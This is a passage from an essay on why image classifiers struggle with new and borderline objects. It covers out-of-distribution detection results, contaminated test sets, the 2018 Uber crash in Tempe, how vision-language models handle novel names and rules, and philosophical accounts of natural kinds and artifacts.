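Li and colleagues tested whether some of the failures come from using the features badly. They trained a simple linear classifier on features from both known and new images, although a real detector would have no new images to train on. The classifier still could not fully separate the harder sets of new images from the known ones. They call the remaining error irreducible, which seems slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might do better with the same features. When they restricted Mahalanobis distance to the most useful features, its AUROC rose by over 10 percentage points on average.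 But the features that worked best for one set of new images worked worse for the others, so choosing them requires knowing what the new objects will be.

Combining feature and softmax scores helped on images of textures but gave no clear advantage on the two other sets. Detection improved slowly with model size. For the largest model, which was trained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier's AUROC was still below 0.95 (a perfect score is 1), and practical detectors did worse.

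Another remedy, outlier exposure, also trains the model on a second collection of images, teaching it to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for those images. This improved the detection of most new kinds of object, but it lowered accuracy on known kinds with an unfamiliar appearance by over 10%, because the model had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of unfamiliar images.

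A related problem is that an "unseen" class may not cover every new kind of object. Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The model then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Bayesian methods estimate the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from limited training data. That uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, even though new kinds of objects remain just as possible. In a test with three classes, detection of such objects got worse as the researchers added training images.

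Generative models estimate p(x), the probability of an image under the training distribution, but detecting new kinds of images also requires assumptions about what those images are like. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is new depend on p(x | new) / p(x), where p(x | new) is its probability under the distribution of new images. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If there are as many dogs as cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds gives a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat. That might suit someone looking for rare breeds, but not someone looking for other species. Li and colleagues conclude that what counts as out-of-distribution is up to the user.

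Their general argument is convincing for a model trained only to separate a fixed list of classes, but it does not establish a limit for models with broader training. Some of the models in their comparison had first been trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, which includes the "new" test classes, and these models detected those classes much better. The classes were missing from the models' list of possible answers, but they had been part of the earlier training.

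*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) presents a similar gap as complementary evidence. In 19 settings, a linear classifier given labelled examples of the new class reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap. Bad scores can also have other causes. One detector scored 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing, because memos, the supposedly new class, were in the training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the detector scored 0.911.

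### Adding words for other things

Newer scores based on a classifier's output have brought modest gains. The method in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which compares the top class score with the others, reduced FPR@95 by 2.26% relative to maximum softmax probability. A larger change is to use a vision-language model such as CLIP and give it words for things outside the list of known classes.

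*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) explains one such method, NegLabel. It selects "negative" words whose meanings are far from the known class names, as stand-ins for unknown classes. The detector then computes how much of the total match goes to the known names:

s(x) = (sum of exp(z) over known names) / (sum of exp(z) over known names and negative words)

The hoverboard in the earlier example scored only −4.0, −5.5 and −7.5 for the three classes, yet softmax labelled it a revolver. If the negative word "skateboard" scores −2.0, the known names contribute 0.023 to a total of 0.158. Their share, s(x), is about 0.15, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the image.

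Language models can also help supply the outside classes. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports that a method using a multimodal language model was better than an earlier language-model method at detecting objects very different from the known classes. This was true for both models tested.

Much of the argument by Li and colleagues does not apply to these methods, because CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, not just the known classes. The methods mostly detect familiar things missing from a particular list. An invention that has no name yet is harder to detect, because the detector can flag it only if it happens to match some other word better than the known names.

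### Which objects are new?

To test a detector, researchers need images that contain nothing from the known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of several popular test sets and found that many contained ImageNet objects. The share was 59.5% for Places, 57.0% for Species and 25.6% for Textures, but only 2.5% for a set of plants from iNaturalist. Some of the supposedly new classes overlapped with known ones, such as "hayfield" with "hay". In other cases the object was incidental, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky, and a detector that correctly recognised it would be marked wrong.

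This affects some of Li and colleagues' evidence. They found that detection of the "striped" images in Textures was no better than chance. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, those stripes often belong to zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so some of the apparent failures may be correct answers. But contaminated test sets do not explain the main result, because Li and colleagues' figures are worse on ImageNet-OOD, whose makers removed such overlaps by hand. The ResNet-18 network accepted 83% of the new images in ImageNet-OOD, compared with 71% in Textures.

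Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a cleaner set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They excluded anything that fits even one of the synonyms for an ImageNet class. The orangutan class lists the scientific name of the Bornean species but also plain "orangutan", so a Sumatran orangutan does not count as new. A northern elephant seal counts as new because it lacks external ears and so does not fit the sea lion class. They also left out any image if they could not tell whether it contained an object from an ImageNet class.

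Yang and colleagues began with ImageNet-21K and excluded more.

| What they excluded | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broader and narrower terms for known classes | frozen dessert | It includes ice cream, a known class |
| All living things | herbivore | It includes cattle, but WordNet does not record the link |
| New members of a broader category that a known class may stand for | cat, if the known classes are "dog" and "vehicle" | The model may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle" |
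| Classes that look alike | viola | People confuse it with the violin, a known class |

The ImageNet-OOD team spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes by hand and another six hours removing images that seemed mislabelled. Their rules conflict with NINCO's. More than half of NINCO's classes come from a collection of species, and ImageNet-OOD would exclude all of those classes. The elephant seal, for example, is a good example of a new object under NINCO's rules but too doubtful to use under ImageNet-OOD's.

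The cat in the table complicates Li and colleagues' experiment with dogs. A model that has learned airplanes, cats and trucks could equally be described as having learned airplanes, animals and trucks, and a dog would then be a known kind of object with a new appearance. The training labels fit both descriptions, so they can't show which is right. Most people would probably say that "cat" means only cats and that the dog is a new kind, but they rely on their knowledge of the word, which the network was never given.

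Both teams had good reason to leave out doubtful images, since a test needs reliable answers. Their tests therefore measure how well detectors find clearly new objects, but give little evidence of how detectors handle objects that may or may not count as new.

Yang and colleagues tested nine methods for detecting new kinds of object on 13 network designs. Even when the objects were clearly new, the more recent methods reacted more strongly to changes in an image's appearance than to new kinds. Zooming in on one photograph of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer, but it made two detectors' scores drop sharply. The recent methods were hardly better at finding new kinds of object than maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier gives to any class.

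### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed how the car's software had classified her. The software had an "other" category for unknown objects.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
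|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

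The software normally predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. So the car detected her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross in front of it.

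The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it might not have predicted her crossing even if it had. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The human operator was supposed to intervene, but had been streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB also named Uber's poor safety culture, the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and weak state oversight as contributing factors, so the crash was not due to classification alone.

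The scene resembled a multi-label image because it contained both a person and a bicycle, but the software gave the pair a single label and discarded useful information whenever that label changed. The case does not show open texture, because any informed person would have described the scene as a woman walking with a bicycle, and all the relevant classes existed.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. It told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's estimate doesn't separate the benefit of better classification from that of keeping the earlier positions.

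### Rare objects on the road

Developers can prepare for unusual objects by searching old recordings for examples. In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had people inspect 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets and mark 90 rare classes, including Segways, wheelchairs and office chairs. Real cows, deer and horses have separate classes from statues of those animals, which makes sense for driving because a real deer may run into the road. Similarly, a ball pictured on a poster does not count as a ball.

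The team chose classes that were as unambiguous as possible and added catch-all labels such as "other real animal" and "other animal statue". An annotator who finds an unlisted animal can use one of these, but still has to decide whether it is real.

The best search method tested reached a mean average precision of 14.27%, on a scale where 100% means that every image containing the object ranks above every image without it. All eight text-based methods returned at least one traffic sign depicting a cow among their top five results for "cow". Under ImageNet-Sketch's rule for drawings, those signs would count as correct. Besides this confusion over concepts, many of the objects were probably too small to recognise, since one model scored 13.51% on the largest third of objects and 1.45% on the smallest third.

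### Acting without a category

A car does not always need to know what an object is before it slows down. Suppose that hitting the object would cost H, braking needlessly would cost B, and p is the probability that the object is something the car must not hit. If braking would prevent the collision, it has the lower expected cost when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H)

If a collision would be 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision without braking is above 1%. In Tempe, the car should have avoided the object whether it was a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown.

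But braking for anything in the way would probably not have prevented that collision. The software first placed the woman partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 30 metres from her. Under Uber's braking limits, the car needed roughly 40 metres to stop. To stop in time, the software had to predict her movement earlier, which it could have tried to do from her successive positions without deciding what kind of object she was.

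Needless braking can also do harm, as Uber's one-second delay illustrates. A car that stops for every drifting plastic bag may be hit from behind, so the software has to tell bags from rocks at least roughly. The category "obstacle" therefore has borderline cases too. As at the school gate, designers can settle these by weighing the harm of each kind of mistake.

A system can also avoid choosing a category by handing the decision to a person, but this works only if the person is paying attention and has time to act. The Uber software did not alert its operator when it began to withhold braking.

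A cautious car could track a hoverboard rider's movement, slow down and leave enough room without classifying the board. But if the car and the rider collide, and traffic law gives pedestrians and vehicles different rights of way, a court may still have to decide whether the rider counted as a pedestrian or a vehicle.

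## Whether language lets models settle new and ambiguous cases

A classifier with a fixed list of classes can label a hoverboard correctly only if "hoverboard" is on the list. Models trained on pictures together with text don't have this limit. A user can give them a new name, a longer description or a written definition without retraining them. This clearly helps with objects that a list left out, but it is less clear whether it helps when people know all the facts about an object and still don't know what to call it.

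### Matching phrases and writing answers

CLIP, whose vectors helped to separate real things from lookalikes, is a contrastive vision-language model. Its training moves the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To classify an image, the program compares its vector u with the vector v of each candidate phrase, usually "a photo of a" followed by a class name. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

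cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (length of u × length of v)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a simplified example with two-number vectors, a photograph of a hoverboard might have the vector (3, 4).

| Phrase | Vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a hoverboard | (5, 12) | 63/65 = 0.97 |
| a photo of a skateboard | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
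| a photo of a revolver | (12, −5) | 16/65 = 0.25 |

Without the first phrase, the answer would be "skateboard". Typing the phrase is enough to add the class, but Su, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *VLM-NCD* that this method can't work for a class that has no name or description yet. Their method groups pictures by their resemblance to one another and to captions from a large database. It can group pictures of an unknown object but doesn't name it.

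A multimodal language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which writes an answer, so it doesn't need candidate phrases. It can answer "a toy that looks like a gun", which is more informative than either "toy" or "gun". It can also apply a definition that the user includes in the prompt.

A free answer can also be broader or narrower than the one the user wanted. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) ranks responses from worst to best: wrong, declining to answer, generic ("dog" for a Samoyed), less specific ("warbler" for a golden-winged warbler) and specific. Almost 75% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers for car and aircraft models were correct but generic. When the researchers asked 64 times and kept the best answer, it was much more specific, so the model had knowledge that it often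 didn't use. Telling it to be specific produced more detail but also more mistakes. The researchers had more success with training that rewarded the model for matching its most specific correct answer for each picture.

A model can answer correctly without settling a borderline case if its answer is broad enough. Calling a hoverboard "a wheeled device" is accurate, but it is little help to someone who has to decide whether the hoverboard may go on the road.

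### Turning free answers back into classes

To compare these models with ordinary classifiers, researchers have to convert the models' answers into classes. Kisel and colleagues did this in three ways, using 31,250 images from 625 ImageNet classes. Their team had relabelled the images.

The multiple-choice test, in which the model chose from four names, turned out to be very easy. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o agreed with the original ImageNet label 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random, and 90.7% when they were classes that another model tended to confuse with the right one. With all 1,000 class names to choose from, it agreed 74.7% of the time.

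In the closed-list test, the model chose from all 1,000 class names. Models sometimes give answers that aren't on the list, and earlier studies counted these as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text encoder to turn the answer and every class name into vectors, and took the nearest class name as the model's answer. In the open test, the model was given no list and named the main object as specifically as it could, and the researchers matched its answer to a class name in the same way. The table shows accuracy on the corrected labels.

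| Model | Closed list | Closed list with mapping | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 72.4% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% |

Two of the models did better without a list and two did worse. The paper reports that the mapping put 31% to 44% of the answers outside the list into a correct class. That range overstates how much the mapping helped, because it includes images that show nothing from any ImageNet class, for which the paper counts every answer as correct. Without those images, the paper's counts give 21% to 40%.

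GPT-4o answered outside the class list for 5.3% of all images but for 16.4% of the images with no valid class. For LLaVA-OneVision, the figures were 26.8% and 42.5%. A classifier with a softmax output can't answer outside its list, but these models did so more often when nothing on it was right. Mapping their answers to the nearest class discards this information.

Correcting the labels raised the scores of all the language models. Google's PaliGemma 2 gained the most, 10.8 points, and GPT-4o gained 6.0, while the supervised classifier EVA-02 lost 0.1. The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. Kisel and colleagues conclude that bad labels and bad tests caused much of the language models' apparent weakness at classification. This seems right, but the gains are somewhat inflated. The new labels count any answer as correct for the 4.3% of images with no valid class, which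 could account for up to 4.3 points of a model's gain.

### When annotators and GPT-4o disagreed

Kisel and colleagues had annotators label the difficult images a second time and showed them four suggestions, one of which was GPT-4o's answer. For about 1,520 of these images, GPT-4o's answer was a valid class missing from the team's labels.

| What annotators did | Images with one label | Images with several labels |
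|---|---|---|
| Adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or with the team's | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Kept at least some of the team's labels and did not add GPT-4o's | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Chose something else | 16.5% | 3.0% |

The first row supports the paper's claim that a language model can usefully assist annotators, but the model should not replace them. If the team had used GPT-4o's answer wherever it differed from the existing label, it would have discarded labels that people still thought correct on a second look in about a third to a half of those cases. Disagreement is a good reason to check an image, but weak evidence about who is right.

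The annotators may have accepted some of GPT-4o's answers because they saw them on the screen, and a newer model might do better. But the team settled these disputes by asking people what they would accept, and a better model wouldn't change that.

### Familiar things with unfamiliar parts

A description can replace a label only if it matches the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models describe what is shown by making small changes to familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. Five leading models of early 2025 made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and only 2.12% for the animals. About three quarters of their answers would have been correct for the normal version. The models' image encoders had captured the extra legs, because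 a simple classifier could recover the correct number from their output 95% of the time.

Later models do better on similar tests but still make many errors on altered images. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original images and 46.7% on altered ones. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, and average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Warning the models that some pictures might be altered raised the average by 4.3 points.

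People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but that score uses the majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. Under time pressure, people scored between about 45% and 96% on the test by Vo and colleagues. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning for the main comparison, though switching it on in four open models added only 3.8 points.

Training models on the specific problem helps, but the improvement is narrow. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), training a small Qwen model on simple drawings with varying numbers of legs raised its score on altered animals from 0% to as much as 34.6%, but improved its score on other altered objects much less.

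Anyone can count a five-legged dog's legs, so it is not a borderline case. The result still matters here because unforeseen cases are often familiar things with one unexpected feature, like Waismann's giant cat. A model that fills in the usual features of a cat might describe an ordinary cat, and readers of the description would have no reason to ask whether the animal was still a cat.

### New names and invented animals

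In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave made-up names to 90 things. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair called a "blomwich", 30 were hybrids, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 resembled nothing real. They changed each picture step by step, for instance by removing one part after another. Models and people rated from 1 to 7 whether the original and the altered object could share the name.

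By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had dropped below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. But the models ranked the kinds of change much as people did, with missing parts mattering more than a new colour. All five models were small or older, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of them, Qwen2-VL, also rated 30% of pairs of completely different objects a 6, so some of the gap may come from a general tendency to agree.

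Tür and colleagues say that the models over-generalise. For an invented object, this can only mean that the models apply the name more widely than most people would. One picture and a name don't determine how many parts the object can lose before the name stops applying, so people's answers are correct only in the sense that most people agree on them.

Names can also affect what a model detects in an image. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) taught two small models names for abstract squiggles, then had them match the squiggles across pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 86.0% of the time after learning ordinary words such as "cup", but 62.8% after learning random strings of characters. The other model did best with the random strings.

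*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, November 2026) tests stronger models. The name comes from a puzzle by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears an unknown word in the presence of a rabbit and can't tell from this alone what it means. The test uses generated pictures of animals that combine the shape of one species with an unrelated surface texture and pattern. A model sees one example of a new concept and a few counterexamples, and has to decide which other pictures fit the concept.

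With three attributes, one example is compatible with seven definitions: shape, texture or pattern alone, any two of them, or all three. A counterexample with the same texture and pattern but a different shape excludes texture alone, pattern alone and the two together. The other four definitions all include shape, but they give different results for an animal with the right shape and a different texture.

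Ogata and colleagues set a rule that only one attribute could matter, which leaves shape. When the prompt omitted this rule, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 71.4% and Gemini 4 Argon 74.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When the prompt included the rule and listed the three kinds of attribute, they scored 88.6% and 90.4%. CLIP, which compared the images without text, scored 60.8%.

The researchers attribute the gap between the two prompts to models' weakness in working out which definitions to consider. That may be part of the explanation, but some of the pictures had no determinate answer without the ruling, so a model could reason perfectly and still be marked wrong.

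The same paper includes photographs of 297 species described since 2025. GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 86.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 85.2%, but scores fell to about 76% when the counterexamples came from the same genus. Biologists had already settled what belongs to each species, so the models mostly needed to detect finer differences, and a clearer definition might not have helped much.

### A rule in the prompt

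In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on the effect of giving models a rule. They collected 1,586 pictures that suggest a wrong count, for example because a mirror doubles the objects or a pack of six bottles has "24" printed on it. They asked models to count the objects with and without a one-line instruction, such as "Do not count mirrored objects".

| Model | Question only | With the matching rule |
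|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.1% | 38.0% |

Telling GPT-6 Astra to count carefully added only 3.1 points, so most of the improvement came from the content of the rule. The low scores are weak evidence about counting in general, because the team kept only pictures that three earlier models had got wrong.

Some of these questions are arguably ambiguous. It is unclear whether "How many apples are there?" includes a reflection, and changing "are there" to "are visible" raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 32.9% to 39.6% in a single run. But reviewers counted the objects without seeing the official answer, and the team removed pictures it found ambiguous. People therefore seem to share a default reading of most of the questions, and the models often miss it.

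Zhang and colleagues also tried stating a purpose instead of a rule. For example, a user who wants to give each friend two CDs can't give away a reflection, so reflected CDs shouldn't be counted. Stating a purpose corrected only 11.9% to 32.7% of the earlier mistakes across the seven types of picture. It worked best where the purpose made clear what counts as one object. These questions also required arithmetic and often a second picture, so the comparison with stated rules is a little unfair. A designer who knows what a label is for should probably still write out the rule that follows from that purpose rather than expect the model to infer it.

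### Can a description replace the decision?

Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park and installs a barrier with a camera. The prompt for the camera's model defines a vehicle as "a device with wheels and a motor, made for carrying people". This covers hoverboards even if nobody on the council had heard of them, whereas a fixed list would have missed them. But if a child arrives on an electric suitcase designed to carry both luggage and its owner, the definition doesn't say whether carrying people has to be the main purpose.

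Arguably, the model doesn't need to decide whether the suitcase is a vehicle. It can write "a child riding a motorised suitcase at walking pace", which is true and clear. Classifying the suitcase would tell the reader nothing more about it. This seems right for a searchable archive or a report to a park keeper. The description is more useful than a label, and the town can apply whatever rule it later adopts.

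The barrier, however, has to open or stay shut. If the prompt requires a yes or no, the model will usually give one, although the definition supports neither. The answer presumably depends on how people used words like "vehicle" and "suitcase" in the training text, and on any later training. None of these experiments traces an answer to its source, but the models' tendency to report the usual number of legs fits this explanation. Ordinary usage is a reasonable place to start, since visitors have to understand the sign at the gate. But the people who wrote about electric suitcases were not deciding who may enter this park, and the town may not notice that it is relying on their usage to decide.

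The description isn't entirely neutral either. "A child sitting on a suitcase" and "a child on a small electric scooter with storage" could both accurately describe the same image but would probably lead a keeper to different decisions. A model that writes a description has already chosen some categories, and anyone who reads only the text has to rely on that choice.

So a description can replace the label when nobody has to act on the category, and otherwise it mostly postpones the decision. Postponing it is still useful, because the prompt could allow a third answer, "the definition doesn't settle this", which keeps the barrier shut and calls the keeper. If the town wants the same decision next time, it can add a line about luggage to the definition. The counting results suggest that a model would follow such a line more reliably than it would infer one from the aim of protecting walkers.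 The new line wouldn't help with a pushchair whose motor assists a parent uphill. The pushchair fits the definition of a vehicle exactly, though the town may never have meant to ban it.

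## What makes a label correct for natural, artifact and social kinds

ImageNet's classes include snakes, sofas and bridegrooms, and the kind of fact that makes a label wrong may differ for each. For example, a town can decide whether a motorised pushchair counts as a vehicle in its park, but it can't decide the species of a snake found there.

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, distinguishes these cases by asking whether everyone could be ignorant of what makes something a member of the category, and whether everyone's beliefs about that could be badly wrong. If the answer to both is yes, the category has what Thomasson calls natural boundaries, which don't depend on anyone's ideas about them.

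### Natural kinds

Natural kinds, such as gold, water and species of snake, are categories that exist in nature whether or not anyone has noticed them. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He held that this liquid is not water, and would not have been water even in 1750, when no chemist could have told the difference. In his view, "water", like "gold", applies only to what shares the hidden structure of the usual samples. Saul Kripke argued similarly that animals that looked exactly like tigers but turned out to be reptiles inside would not be tigers. On this view, the label "tiger" on a photograph of such a reptile is wrong even if nobody ever examines the inside of the animal.

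The ImageNet snake that Volkov and colleagues relabelled from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" fits this view well. The sidewinder is a rattlesnake from the deserts of North America, and its horns evolved separately from the viper's. The old label was wrong because of the animal's ancestry, and it would have been wrong even if every annotator had chosen it.

The team did not examine the snake. Tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah is good evidence for the new label, because wild sidewinders live in Utah and horned vipers don't. But the biologist could have photographed a viper in a zoo or on a trip to Morocco. The new label would then be wrong too, again because of a fact about the snake.

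Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet he still meant elms by "elm", because other people could tell them apart. A labeller can rely on experts in the same way. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier research in which, for closely related categories, one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels. Averaging removes random errors, but ten people who have never heard of a sidewinder will probably all mislabel it in the same way.

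People also tend to treat animal categories as if they had sharp edges. In *Domain differences in absolute judgments of category membership*, 42 adults judged either the typicality or the category membership of 293 animals and artifacts. Membership judgments were more all-or-nothing than typicality judgments for animals, but not for artifacts. This is evidence about what people believe, and it doesn't settle whether animal categories really have sharp edges.

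### Where hidden structure gives no answer

In 2006 a hunter in the Canadian Arctic shot a white bear with brown patches. DNA tests showed that its mother was a polar bear and its father a grizzly, a type of brown bear. ImageNet has separate classes for polar bears and brown bears. A labeller who knows the animal's parentage still has to decide whether to use one label, both or neither.

Biologists also define species in more than one way, such as by which animals can breed with each other or by which share a distinct line of descent. Forest and savanna elephants in Africa have been genetically distinct for a very long time but still interbreed in some places where they meet. The International Union for Conservation of Nature treated them as one species until 2021 and has treated them as two since. ImageNet's class "African elephant" also carries the scientific name *Loxodonta africana*,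 which in the newer classification covers only the savanna elephant. A photograph of a forest elephant therefore fits the class's English name but not its scientific name.

Pluto is the best-known case of this sort. Astronomers were finding icy bodies beyond Neptune that resembled Pluto, including Eris, which is more massive. Pearson explains in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t* (2026) that if Pluto was a planet, Eris seemed to be one too, and it was unclear where the list would end. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union, which names celestial bodies, voted to define a planet in the Solar System as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit (IAU, 2006). Pluto fails only the last condition.

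That definition passed by such a large majority that nobody counted the votes. A resolution making Pluto the prototype of a new category passed 237 to 157, and another on "Plutonian objects" failed 183 to 186. The astronomers promised in a footnote to establish a procedure for assigning borderline objects to "dwarf planet" or other categories, so they did not expect their definition to settle every case.

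It is hard to say what mistake, if any, a labeller made by calling Pluto a planet in 2005. Wong (2026), in *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish*, thinks that history helps mark out natural categories, from species to minerals to planets. If so, the astronomers who voted to reclassify Pluto in 2006 recognised a real difference, just as biologists did when they grouped whales with other mammals. But many planetary scientists prefer a definition based on roundness, which also picks out a real group of objects. Under that definition, Pluto and dozens of other worlds would be planets, perhaps including the Moon.

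NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in April 2026 that he wanted Pluto to be classified as a planet again. The astronomer Mike Brown replied that a reversal would be based more on nostalgia than on science (Brown (2026), in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet*). Their dispute is mostly about which of several real patterns the word "planet" should follow, and hidden structure can't settle that. They don't seem to disagree about Pluto's orbit, size or geology.

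A discovery from July 2026 is a closer example of open texture. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) describes a gaseous world, almost as large as Jupiter, that circles a brown dwarf. A brown dwarf is heavier than a planet but too light to be a star, and this one circles a star. Astronomers did not know whether to call the gaseous world a moon or a planet. The 2006 definition doesn't settle the question because it covers only bodies in the Solar System.

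### Artifacts and their makers

An artifact is something a person made on purpose, such as a chair or a screwdriver. Chairs share no chemical structure or ancestry, so something else must determine whether the label "chair" is correct.

Thomasson points out that if function determines whether an artifact's label is correct, it can't mean what the object is able to do. A broken screwdriver is still a screwdriver, and a metal snow-coaster shaped like a wok isn't a wok, even if it could be just as good for frying vegetables. Kelemen and Carey (2007), among others, appeal to the function that the maker intended, which gives the right answer in both cases. But it gives the wrong answer for a chair built purely for show by someone who hopes nobody will ever sit on it.

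The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that chairs are the things people have successfully made intending them to belong to the same kind as existing chairs. This definition includes the show chair. Thomasson objects that whoever made the first knife had no existing knives to refer to, and that different cultures could invent knives independently. The intention is also not enough if the maker doesn't know what a chair is, as in Bloom's example of a madman who heaps up a little dirt, expects people to sit on it and announces that it is a chair.

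Thomasson's own condition, slightly simplified, is this:

x is a K only if x results from a largely successful intention to make a K, by someone whose idea of Ks largely matches that of some earlier makers (if there were any)

If a potter sets out to make a cup but the clay flies off the wheel and hits the walls, the potter has not made a cup. If the result has a gap in its base and leaks, it may still be a cup, but a bad one. Thomasson thinks the vagueness of "largely" is appropriate because "cup" is also vague.

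On this account, whether an artifact's label is correct depends on what the maker intended and how well the maker succeeded. A photograph can't show an intention, but it may contain the maker's own words. ReImageNet has an attribute for objects identifiable only by reading text in the picture, such as a plain bottle that could hold shampoo or lotion. On the 284 single-class images with only this attribute, GPT-5.4 was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 77.9% on all single-class images. EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained without language, was right on 82.0% of the 284 images, compared with 88.8% of all single-class images.

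The word "largely" also allows an idea to change gradually. Keys were once metal cylinders with intricate ends, and now some are plastic cards. Knickerbockers, loose breeches for men, developed separately into women's trousers and women's underwear. Adding machines developed into computers. Thomasson doesn't say where one kind ends and the next begins, and calls that "a relatively boring issue". It is most of the difficulty for a labeller deciding whether a photograph of a hotel key card shows a key, though it may be boring in a theory of what artifacts are.

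### What people call a boat

Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested whether people classify artifacts by function. They collected descriptions of what 12 ordinary kinds of object look like and what they are for. Forty other people then read descriptions of objects and rated whether each belonged to its category, from 1 ("definitely is not") through 4 ("can't decide") to 7 ("definitely is"). One description was of an ordinary wool sweater with buttons down the front. Another was of an unusual object that gave the same extra warmth over a shirt but was made of rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves.

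The ordinary objects had an average rating of 6.58 and the unusual ones 4.35. Five of the 12 unusual objects were rated below the midpoint even though they served the usual function, so the right function was not enough for membership.

In the second experiment, 56 people read about objects that looked normal but had various functions. The table uses the boat as an example, but the ratings are averages over all 12 categories.

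| What the boat-shaped object is for | Average rating | Categories above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying people over water | 6.54 | not reported |
| Holding prisoners or exiles offshore | 5.17 | 11 of 12 |
| Sheltering and moving marine animals | 4.67 | 9 of 12 |
| Collecting samples, with nobody allowed on board | 4.14 | 7 of 12 |

Malt and Johnson conclude that the usual function is not necessary either. The evidence for this is weaker, because a rating of 4.14 is very close to "can't decide". One could also object that they described the functions too narrowly, since a boat without people still carries equipment over water. They reply that a broader function, such as keeping things above water, would also fit rafts and life preservers. Function clearly matters, since the ratings fell, but it doesn't seem to determine the category alone.

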